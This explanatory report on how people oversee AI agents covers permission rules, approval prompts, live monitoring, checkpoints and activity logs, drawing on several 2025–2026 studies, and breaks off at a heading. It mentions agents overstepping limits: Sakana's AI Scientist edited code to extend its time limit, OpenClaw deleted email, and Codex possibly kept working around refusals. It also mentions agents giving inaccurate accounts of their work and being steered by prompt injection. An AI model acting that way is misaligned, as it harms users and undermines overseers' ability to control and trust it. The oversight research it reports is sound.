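One group approved or denied every action. A second had automatic review, in which a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, and five actions outside the rules' four categories ran automatically. Every prompt described the action in the same plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

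| | Approval of every action | Automatic review plus prompts | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| **Overreach blocked** | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| **Prompts per person** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Total time, including setup** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model in the automatic-review group flagged all seven overreach actions, so those that went ahead did so with a participant's approval. Automatically blocking every flagged action would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven actions the task needed.

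After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Per person, standing rules let through 1.4 more unrequested actions than approval of every action and 1.0 more than automatic review. Participants in all three groups let the assistant complete most of the work they had asked for.

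The rules reduced the number of approval prompts but didn't save much time. Writing them took roughly half a minute, so participants saved only about 13 seconds on average compared with approving everything, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The saving should grow if the same rules stay in use for weeks.

### What happened under "ask"

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" in all four categories, so their rules amount to ordinary permission prompts for any important action.

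These 35 people faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. So participants explicitly approved 90% of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, and "allow" rules accounted for the other 10%.

The "never" rules blocked the actions they were meant to block, but they also blocked 11 that were needed for the task. In the traveller's case, a rule against all spending would stop the agent from buying a lounge pass, but also from booking her ride.

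Participants with standing rules approved each of the seven actions more often than the other groups did. The last column covers only those whose rule was "ask":

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rule of "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
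| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |

### Preference and commitment

Yan attributes the weak protection to people knowing they want a say over spending or deletion but being unwilling or unable to write a rule that decides those cases in advance. An "ask" rule blocks nothing by itself, even though it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never".

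The participants' earlier answers only partly support this reading. Before the simulated day, everyone judged two examples from each category, using the same three options. Among the people who later wrote rules, the two answers differed in 66 of 140 cases, and 53 of those became "ask" rules. In another 52 cases, both answers were "ask", and 51 of those became "ask" rules. Only ten "ask" rules came from people who had answered "allow" both times or "never" both times. Two examples are limited evidence of what someone wants, but most people who wrote "ask" rules seem to have done so because they wanted to decide case by case.

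Other studies suggest that people sometimes choose "ask" deliberately. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students gave a general-purpose agent wide latitude on low-stakes work but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible or visible to others. They objected more to unauthorised actions than to wrong answers. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) also distinguished between delegating the work and delegating the important decisions.

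People had another good reason to avoid firm rules, since three of the four categories mixed wanted and unwanted actions. The exception was private information, which the task never required. A rule of "never" would have prevented 32 approved intrusions without blocking any wanted action, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for private information. They could not have known when they wrote the rule that the task would not require it.

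It is harder to explain why they then approved so much. Some of the difference arises because people strongly opposed to an agent reading their messages could set "never", which left a more willing group to answer the prompts. But even with those people counted, the agent read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with standing rules (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 who approved every action (35%).

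Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the people who answered the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach. People with standing rules were not in more of a hurry either. They spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the group that approved everything. The gap also remains if the airport call, which most people thought harmless, is excluded. The three designs would then have blocked about 68%, 60% and 45% of overreach.

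Perhaps people who had just written rules assumed that any request reaching them had already passed a check. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons, so this is a guess.

The best evidence for Yan's reading is that some people reversed a firm refusal. In 56 cases, participants with an "ask" rule were prompted to approve a kind of action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. Some may have given in to a request that sounded helpful, and others may have reconsidered once they saw that the insurance cost only $12. A person can reasonably accept an offer that goes beyond the original task, but the study counts this as a failure to block overreach. It would be fairer to treat the blocking rates as a measure of how often people held the agent to its task than of how often they avoided harm.

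### Doubts about the comparison

Yan is the study's only author and ran it without institutional backing or formal ethics review. Participants had no money or private messages at stake, and one scripted day cannot show how they would manage their rules over several months.

Yan at first assigned people to the three designs at random, but only 16 of the first 94 usable participants were in the standing-rules group, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone. The later recruits did not create the result, since the gap was larger among the first 94, at 25.0 points below approval of every action and 19.0 below automatic review. The small group is still a little worrying, because chance would rarely produce groups of 34, 44 and 16 if each design was equally likely. People may have abandoned the version with the extra setup step more often, and those who stayed might have been unusually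 patient or agreeable.

Making several comparisons raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. After Yan corrected for this, the difference from approval of every action remained statistically significant, but the difference from automatic review did not (adjusted p = 0.068, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The designs also differed in ways other than who wrote the rules, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing them. It is reasonable to conclude that these four broad rules did not protect people better than prompts alone, and probably protected them less than approving every action.

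### Why these participants caught more than professionals

The non-experts who approved every action refused 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required. Anthropic's professional testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in long coding sessions, but their job was much harder, so the comparison does not show that the non-experts were more vigilant.

Readable descriptions probably explain much of the gap. "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" is clear as written, whereas a tester had to work out what a command would do. Wauters's browser game gives some idea of how much readability matters, because its players judged clear and obscure threats in the same short sessions. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 52.5% of those that hid an attack behind a familiar script name, even though the attack code was visible in the agent's history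 just above the prompt.

Yan's participants also had much more practice at finding something to refuse. Seven of the 18 actions in that study were overreach, while each tester saw a single dangerous command. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because people in the automatic-review group refused slightly less of the overreach than those who saw all 18 actions, even though it made up seven of their ten prompts.

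The short session probably explains less, since Anthropic's testers did badly even before they had time to tire.

Preparation may matter more. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". Before the simulated day, they had also answered questions about unrequested purchases, public posts, deletions, and access to financial accounts and private messages, which closely matched the overreach they later saw. Anthropic's testers believed they were there to code. The traveller's position is somewhere between the two. Her prompts would be easy to read, but overreach would be rare and nobody would have asked her about it just beforehand, so she would probably refuse less of it than Yan's participants did.

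### Narrower rules

Yan suggests that software could learn from a user's repeated answers and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. If the traveller keeps approving messages to her sister, the agent could offer to send those without asking and continue to ask about new recipients. She would then mostly avoid having to choose between an unlimited "allow" and repeated prompts. But the software could learn the wrong rule from approvals she gave when she was tired.

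According to Yan, tests in *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) showed that a rule drawn from one decision may also fail to fit a later one. The researchers built six "permission assistants" that divide decisions between the user and the software in different ways, and tested them in three scenarios. One of the assistants turns a single answer into a broader rule.

In an example from Brigham and colleagues, someone emails the user to ask for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and often only the user can tell. If she approves the request because she recognises her cousin, a rule to send event details to anyone who asks would also send them to strangers. A rule that names the cousin is safe, but she will have to decide again when an aunt writes.

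None of the six assistants was best in every situation. Brigham and colleagues used simulated users, so their tests can show how a rule behaves after a given answer, but not how real people would answer.

Narrow rules also take work to maintain. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that turns a request, such as one for access to July's calendar, into a formal permission that the user can check and edit before it takes effect. But if one permission covers October and another covers the whole year, deleting the first doesn't remove access to October, and users have to notice the overlap themselves.

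People may also change their rules as they get used to an agent. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask", but they wrote their rules before seeing any approval prompts. Many programmers who use Claude Code have written broad "allow" rules after the product had been asking them for approval. According to Anthropic, the share who had written any rule allowing shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks in June 2026. After a month of "ask", some of Yan's participants might well switch to "allow" too. Anthropic limits this in Claude Code, where automatic review ignores "allow" rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.

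For reversible actions, Yan proposes replacing the prompt with a short countdown, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. The traveller could then let it archive her newsletters without answering 140 questions, but she would have to be watching the screen to stop it from archiving the wrong message.

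## Watching an agent while it works

A countdown helps the traveller only if she is looking at the screen when it starts, and most of what she can do during a task also depends on her watching. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, concluded from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents that people need four things to oversee an agent: knowledge of what it can and cannot do, a view of its actions, control over its behaviour, and the chance to intervene in time. Products often offer a pause button and leave the rest to the user, but the button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

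### From seeing an action to stopping it

Suppose the agent is about to delete the traveller's lease along with a batch of old newsletters. Watching the agent will save the lease only if she sees that it has selected the message, understands that the next call will delete it permanently, realises that a lease does not belong in the batch, and stops the agent before it makes the call.

Users can miss an agent's actions because agents work quickly. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people supervise an agent that used a browser. Eight said they switched between a panel that showed the agent's plan and another that showed its actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. The display can also be wrong. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise three existing agents, and the most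 common error was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and its screen. In a travel task, the list read "click July 4th" while the screen showed 9 July selected.

Someone can see an agent's action clearly and still not know what it means. In Tang and colleagues' study, thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Passi and Singh describe a harder case involving Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", which runs experiments automatically. When some experiments ran past the researchers' time limit, the system tried to extend the limit by editing the code, which on a screen would look like any other file edit.

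Longer tasks are also harder to watch. In Anthropic's autonomy study, the median turn in Claude Code (the work between the user's message and the agent's next stop) lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough for anyone to watch. But the longest turns, one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn.

Some agents also divide a job among sub-agents that work at the same time. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that "you can't really perceive" what the sub-agents are doing. If the traveller has one agent sorting her mail and another booking the car, she can watch only one of them closely. Many people don't try to watch. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. A user also can't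 watch a Dot that carries on after she closes the app.

Even a user who notices an error in time needs a way to stop the agent. Yue's typed messages did not stop OpenClaw from deleting her email. A stop control needs to work outside the model and be accessible from whatever device the user has with her.

These difficulties are worst on the most demanding jobs, and people seem to supervise those jobs less. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls from its business customers, humans were involved to some degree in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified a human where there was none.

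### Less approval, more interruption

Anthropic's study also found that more experienced users let the agent act without asking more often, but also interrupted it more. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% among more experienced users.

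Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Some experienced users may also have learned when their help is likely to matter, in which case they are supervising as much as before but directing their attention better.

The same numbers are also consistent with users supervising less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that experienced users grant more freedom "but don't intervene much more often". They interrupted about four more times per hundred turns, while the share of sessions with no approvals doubled. About 91 turns in a hundred still ran without an interruption. Users may have watched some of those turns attentively and found nothing wrong, but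 usage records don't show whether they were watching.

In 32% of cases, people interrupted the agent to correct it or supply technical context it lacked, and in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but these categories don't distinguish stopping a dangerous command from changing a design the user didn't like.

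Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start than those who gave up. Anthropic reports the two rates separately, so the people who turned off approvals may not be the ones who interrupted more.

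The rise in interruptions makes it unlikely that experienced users simply stop watching. The study is good evidence that people change how they supervise, but weak evidence that the new way is safer, because Anthropic did not count the mistakes that nobody interrupted.

It is weaker still for people who use agents outside programming. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before releasing it. The traveller cannot test an email after the agent has sent it. The programmers also moved away from approvals gradually, but automatic review has been the default in most Claude apps since October. A new user may now start with the hands-off arrangement that others reached after hundreds of sessions, but without their sense of when to step in.

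Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It mostly stopped to offer a choice of approaches, collect information or clarify the request, and in 11% of stops it asked for approval before an action. These stops reduce the need for users to watch the agent only if it stops at the right moments, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not.

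In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people do both, presumably for different tasks. Most respondents (70.1%) said they pay more attention when the work is important or risky, and 31.8% said they pay less once an agent has proved reliable.

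The survey also found that 42.1% sometimes skim or skip the agent's reasoning because they are tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount of text. One interviewee felt that following it closely would turn them from a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". People who skip the reasoning can still interrupt when they see something wrong, but they have one less way to notice it. The 69.2% who say they interrupt "when necessary" may therefore miss many cases where they should.

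### What people notice and what they miss

Experiments can measure those missed occasions because the researchers know where the problems are. Tang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of dark patterns, which are design tricks that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Their 22 participants, nearly all graduates, did eight online tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on another eight. The researchers did not tell them the study was about manipulation.

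People avoided ten of the tricks more often when supervising the agent than when working alone. They avoided four every time in both conditions, and did worse on the remaining two. These are some of the tricks that caught the most people:

| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful options selected in advance** | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| **Confusing questions** | 45.5% | 81.8% |
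| **Pressure to disclose personal data** | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| **Important information hidden on the page** | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| **Compulsory registration** | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage comes from only about eleven people, so the difference for registration could easily be due to chance. A good deal of the improvement also came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and this counted as avoiding the trick whether or not they had noticed it. The traveller could also protect herself by stopping the agent, but she would then have to find a car herself. Some of the improvement may also be due to Operator, which the researchers chose because it avoided more tricks on its own than the other agents they tested.

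Participants noticed manipulation less often while supervising. They reported seeing none 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they did the tasks themselves. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people watch what the agent is doing and ignore the rest of the page. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Similarly, the traveller might check that a $54 car is leaving at the right time and miss a $38 car just below it.

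The experiment used recordings, which participants could pause or skip but not redirect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to real use in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, where 48 people supervised agents on live websites. The researchers compared four ways of dividing the work between person and agent. Those based on a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but people's ability to stop such an action once it was visible did not improve as much. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a decision was needed.

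That fits the finding that Claude Code users are more willing to reject plans than individual actions. It also suggests that a product can help its users more by keeping the agent away from a bad action than by showing them the action as it happens.

Mistakes are especially hard to catch when an agent's work appears to succeed. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming knowledge to complete six short tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a mistake in the other two. Although participants knew that passing the check did not guarantee correct code, they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

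A visible failure made people more alert, but not for long. When a task with a hidden mistake came straight after one that had visibly failed, participants fixed the mistake in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the real drop may be much smaller. Still, it suggests that the traveller, after a scare over one deleted email, may not stay watchful for the rest of the evening.

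Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden mistakes in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second. By then they had seen the results of their first three tasks, which may have taught them what they were missing, but practice could also explain the improvement.

### Checks at chosen points

If users can't realistically watch an agent continuously, it could stop for a check at points where an uncorrected error would cause serious problems. Seven of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' first study disliked having to check only at the end. Six said they were still unsure when to look, even when they could take control at any time. The researchers therefore built a model that chooses when users should check.

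In the model, each step has a known chance of being correct, and one mistake spoils every step after it. If this chance is *p* for every step, the chance that *n* steps in a row are all correct is *pⁿ*. At each check, the user looks at whether the work so far is right. If it isn't, she goes through the steps since the last confirmed one until she finds the first error and corrects it, and the agent redoes everything from that point. An extra check takes time but reduces the expected time spent finding and redoing mistakes, so the best schedule is the one with the lowest total.

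One of the experiment's shopping tasks had eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of being correct, so the chance of a perfect run was 0.875⁸, or about 34%. Suppose the agent makes a mistake at step two. If the user checks only at the end, the agent redoes seven steps, which takes 140 seconds at 20 seconds each. If she also checks after step four, it redoes three steps in 60 seconds. The extra check is worthwhile if it takes her less than the 80 seconds it saves, but it is wasted if the first four steps are correct.

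Zhou and colleagues tested these schedules with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The scheduled checks reduced the average time per task from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%, compared with a single check at the end. Nearly all of the benefit came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late errors took 4.5% longer. Even so, 39 of the 48 participants preferred the scheduled checks.

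Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so participants had good reason to look carefully. The experiment therefore shows that well-timed checks save time for people who are already looking for mistakes, but not that the checks would keep people attentive through a month of tasks that mostly go right. As agents become more accurate, the model schedules fewer checks, and more of them find no error.

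The model also measures only time, and assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. That assumption works for filling a shopping basket, but not for making a payment or emailing the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The best time for the traveller to check is after the agent has chosen a car and the messages to archive, but before it pays for or changes anything. She could leave it alone while it searches, which takes up most of the time.

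### Whether agents make their overseers worse

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people get worse at supervising agents with practice: "Oversight degrades the overseer." Supervising an agent takes attention, judgement and knowledge of the task, and the paper argues that using the agent weakens all three.

The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When a machine takes over routine work, the operator is left with the cases it can't handle. These are the hardest cases, and she is less prepared for them because she has less practice and knows less about what has been happening. The problem gets worse as the machine improves, because she has to step in less often.

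Later research distinguished several parts of this problem. One is automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less when it usually works. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another is the loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around her. An operator who only receives reports from an automated system can find it hard to take over suddenly. A third is skill loss, which happens more slowly as people stop doing the work themselves.

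Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents combine all three. The user has her own goal to pursue while she supervises, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, so she starts to rely on shortcuts. They cite, among other evidence, an interview study of 17 experienced developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), which found that the developers used shortcuts such as treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Users who do this scrutinize the plan when they need to scrutinize the actions.

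Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Companies use approvals and other signs of satisfaction to evaluate and train agents. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and raise fewer questions, which would give users even less reason to look closely. This risk is plausible, but they have not measured it in a deployed agent.

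The evidence for complacency is stronger than the evidence for lasting skill loss. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people had weaker brain connectivity while writing essays with a language model, but this doesn't show that they became worse writers or supervisors. Self-reports are more direct evidence. For example, a graduate student told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty". But people may not judge their own decline accurately.

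Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment offers some support for the first half of the argument. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, so losing skill would probably make someone a worse overseer. But people who often delegated long tasks to AI did no worse than those who rarely did. The study had only 36 participants and a single session, so it could easily have missed a gradual decline. Settling the matter would require following the same people for months or years.

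One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to settle into good habits. Habits that make sense with today's agents may also be unnecessary with better ones. But Passi and Singh expect reliable agents to be harder to oversee, because users become complacent and seldom see a failure.

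The traveller's most likely loss is situation awareness. After an agent has sorted her mail for six months, she will still know how to delete a newsletter, but she may no longer know which companies write to her, and so may not notice that her landlord's letters have stopped appearing.

### Remedies and their costs

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and want developers and employers to combine them. Some make the user think before she approves. She might record her own answer before seeing the agent's, or respond to a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The traveller could write down that she needs to leave at 6:45 and then compare this with the booking. This is more promising than an extra click, which did little for people facing browser warnings, because she has to think about the journey to do it. But it takes effort, and Mitchell and colleagues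 cite early evidence that users tend to dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

Other remedies reduce the number of decisions. The agent could work freely within fixed limits, then present a completed batch of changes for review. This resembles Zhou and colleagues' checkpoints and is probably the easiest proposal to fit into a consumer product. The traveller could approve all 140 newsletters in one decision before the agent archives them, but could still miss the one message that doesn't belong.

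Employers could also test whether supervision is working. They might track whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much, or plant known errors, called canaries, and see who catches them. Anthropic's swapped commands were in effect a canary test. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give some support to measuring time, since participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that difference must be the time spent making the fix. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two groups, so more intrusive monitoring may add little.

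Planted errors might also keep people alert, but if alertness fades after a single correct task, an employer would need to plant many. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which a manager could reuse to judge performance. Staff who know someone is timing them can also leave a review open longer without reading it.

The remaining proposals are breaks, rotation between tasks, training, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from the work they approve. These are sensible responses to fatigue and skill loss, and some, such as rotation, would work even when a reviewer doesn't realise she is tired. But Mitchell and colleagues did not test the combination, and most of the measures require a staff. The traveller can't hand over to a colleague after an hour, and she benefits from the work she approves because she wants her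 inbox tidied. She could take a break, or sort her own mail one week a month to keep track of what normally arrives, but either would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save her.

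## Keeping and reading logs

A log lets the traveller check her agent's work afterwards, even if she spent the evening packing instead of watching the agent. This only works if the log records the right details and she reads it.

### What a log should hold

A useful log entry gives the time, the tool call and its result, the data the agent touched, the permission it used, and who or what approved the action. It should also link to the instruction that started the work. Anthropic's monitoring service for companies using Claude Cowork comes close to this. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the service records every tool call, whether it succeeded and how long it took. It also records whether the user approved or rejected the action, or whether it ran automatically under an existing permission. All the events that follow from one prompt share an identifier,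 so an investigator can reconstruct what Claude did in response.

Here is a hypothetical log of the traveller's Thursday evening. Her instruction was: "Tidy my inbox and book a car to the airport for my flight tomorrow. Archive, don't delete. Spend $60 at most."

| Time | Tool call | Data touched | Permission used | Approved by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **19:02** | Read messages | 200 recent messages | Read mail | Standing rule | 200 messages returned |
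| **19:04** | Archive messages | 140 messages, listed by ID | Archive mail | Standing rule | Archived |
| **19:05** | Delete message | "Your lease renewal" | None | Nobody | Blocked |
| **19:06** | Search for cars | Home address, flight time | Search ride company | Standing rule | Five cars, $38 to $71 |
| **19:08** | Book car | Home address, payment card | Pay up to $60 | User, by prompt | Booked for 6:45, $54 |
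| **19:09** | Send email | Colleague's address, travel dates | Send mail | Standing rule | Sent |

She can tell from this log that the agent tried to delete her lease despite her instruction, and that software stopped it. She can use the list of IDs to find the archived messages and restore any she wants. She can also see that the agent emailed a colleague, which was not part of the task, and that a standing rule allowed it. She knows which rule to change if she does not want this to happen again.

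The log does not show why the agent chose a $54 car when it had found one for $38, whether she read the prompt before approving the booking, or which of the 140 messages she would have kept. If she suspects that a prompt injection caused the email to her colleague, she can search the 200 messages for an instruction to send it. Finding one would make an injection likely but would not prove it. If the log covers only her mail and ride tools, it will not include anything the agent did in a browser.

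The permission column could also have settled whether Muse exceeded its permissions when it gave a Facebook Marketplace buyer Robb's address.

The instruction is hard to record because the user's words may differ from what was in the model's context when it acted. A log that stored the model's context at each call would have shown Yue whether compaction had removed her instruction to wait. Instructions kept in files can also change. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains that Claude can update a folder's instructions on its own during a session, so a log needs to keep the version that applied when Claude acted.

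### Records and the agent's own account

If the traveller asks the agent what it did with her inbox, the model will generate an answer from whatever remains in its context. The answer may well be right, but it could leave out the email to her colleague or describe a failed call as a success. A prompt injection could also instruct the model not to mention a forwarded bank statement.

Software outside the model creates an independent record by logging each tool call that passes through it. What the model later writes about a call doesn't change the entry, so only the independent record is evidence of what the agent did. The agent's own account is a claim to check against that record. In Michael and Roesner's test with an email draft, for example, the browser's record showed that Claude had marked the action as not requiring approval, but it could not confirm Claude's explanation for doing so.

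In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of 115 respondents had doubted whether agents were taking the actions they claimed. One interviewee steps in when an agent reports a change but does not show it. Another had refused several of Codex's requests, and Codex then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether it was respecting the refusals or had found a way around them. A list of its tool calls would probably have shown which it was doing.

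The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. They also want organisations to check whether agents did what they said they would do. Their advice covers user prompts, tool calls, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, and they recommend logging tool use in a form that people can read.

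The agencies also advise logging changes to an agent's identity and privileges, and auditing these regularly. Suppose someone gave the traveller's agent permission to delete mail on Tuesday and removed that permission on Wednesday. On Thursday her settings page would look the same as it did on Monday, and only a record of the changes would explain the missing mail.

A log is also much less useful if the agent can edit it. The agencies recommend running agents without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In their software-update agent scenario, a person would then have reviewed the employee's request to "clean up the firewall logs" before the agent could act on it. Review makes more sense than a complete ban on deletion, since organisations have good reasons to delete old logs, including privacy.

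An accurate, unaltered log can still be misleading. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual job, which delays detection. Giving each agent its own identity at least separates its actions from those of people and other agents. At home, an agent often acts through the user's own account, so the traveller's email provider might record the agent's message to her colleague as one she wrote herself.

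Still, some of her most independent records come from the services an agent uses. Her card statement will show a $54 payment, and the ride company will have the booking, whatever the agent reports. These records require no setup, but each covers only one service. Her sent folder is less reliable, because an agent with permission to delete mail could delete the message to her colleague.

### What users and administrators can get

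Claude Cowork shows users its progress and reasoning during a task and saves the session to their account. Anthropic's *Set up Cowork to work the way you do* describes a panel that lists each step, including the files Claude is reading. Users can return to the session later but cannot share it. If the traveller needed to show her bank what happened, she would probably have to take screenshots.

Individual users can also export their data. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* lists chat history and account information but does not mention Cowork tasks or tool calls, so the traveller should check what her export contains before relying on it as a log.

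Businesses can get a good deal more, depending on their plan:

| Claude record | Who can get it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| **Session history** | Every Cowork user | Steps, reasoning and results of the user's own tasks |
| **Data export** | Individuals, and business users if an owner allows it | Chat history, and account data for individuals |
| **Event stream** | Administrators on Team and Enterprise plans | Tool calls, connected folders and approval decisions |
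| **Compliance API** | Enterprise customers | Transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions, with user IDs and times |
| **Audit logs** | Owners on Enterprise plans | Sign-ins, and chats or projects created and deleted |

The event stream sends nothing until an administrator sets it up. By default, it leaves out the text of prompts, Claude's responses and the inputs to its tools. Administrators can include these for sessions started in the desktop app, but not for those started on the web or a phone. An investigator might therefore see that an agent sent an email at 19:09 but not what the email said.

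Anthropic lists dozens of events that its audit logs record, from changing a user's name to deleting a project, but agents' tool calls are not on the list. A company with only these logs could show that an employee had signed in, but not what her agent did. An export of the logs covers the past 180 days, slightly less than the six months for which EU law will require deployers to keep the logs of high-risk systems.

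Logging has also lagged behind the products. In March 2026, Anthropic's audit logs, Compliance API and data exports didn't include Cowork activity, and Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a later update, still in beta, that closed part of this gap. The update doesn't cover Claude Code on the web, or sessions run through cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company could therefore have a full transcript of one programmer's Claude Code session but no record in the same system of a colleague's session in a browser.

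OpenAI similarly limits its Compliance Platform, which includes audit, sign-in and app logs, to ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, according to its *Compliance API documentation*. OpenAI describes the exported files as immutable, meaning nobody can change them once they are written. Dots are also available on the cheaper Business plan, so a small company can give its staff always-on agents without getting this platform. Anthropic's Team customers are in much the same position, with Cowork and the event stream but no Compliance API.

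OpenAI says people who have a Dot can review its work. However, the finished work may not show everything the Dot read. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that Dots also look through connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. This research is read-only, so it leaves no visible change in the traveller's inbox. If a Dot read her medical letters overnight, she could find out only from a log that records what it reads.

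In 2025, Google's Gemini app saved users' activity for 18 months by default, and users could change this to three or 36 months. That is long enough to investigate most mistakes if the saved activity includes the agent's individual actions as well as the conversation.

### How long records last

When someone deletes a Claude conversation or Cowork task, it disappears from her history immediately, and Anthropic normally removes it from its storage within 30 days. But Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that the company can keep chats for up to two years if its systems flag them as breaking its rules. If a user allows Anthropic to train models on her chats, it can keep a version without identifying details for up to five years. If the traveller deleted her session, she could no longer open it to find out which messages her agent had archived, even if Anthropic still had a copy.

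She should therefore keep a task's history at least until she has had time to discover a mistake. That might be a day for a ride to the airport, but a missing tax document might not matter until the following spring. Enterprise customers can set their own retention periods, according to Anthropic's *Can you delete data that I sent via Team and Enterprise plans?*.

### Whether people read them

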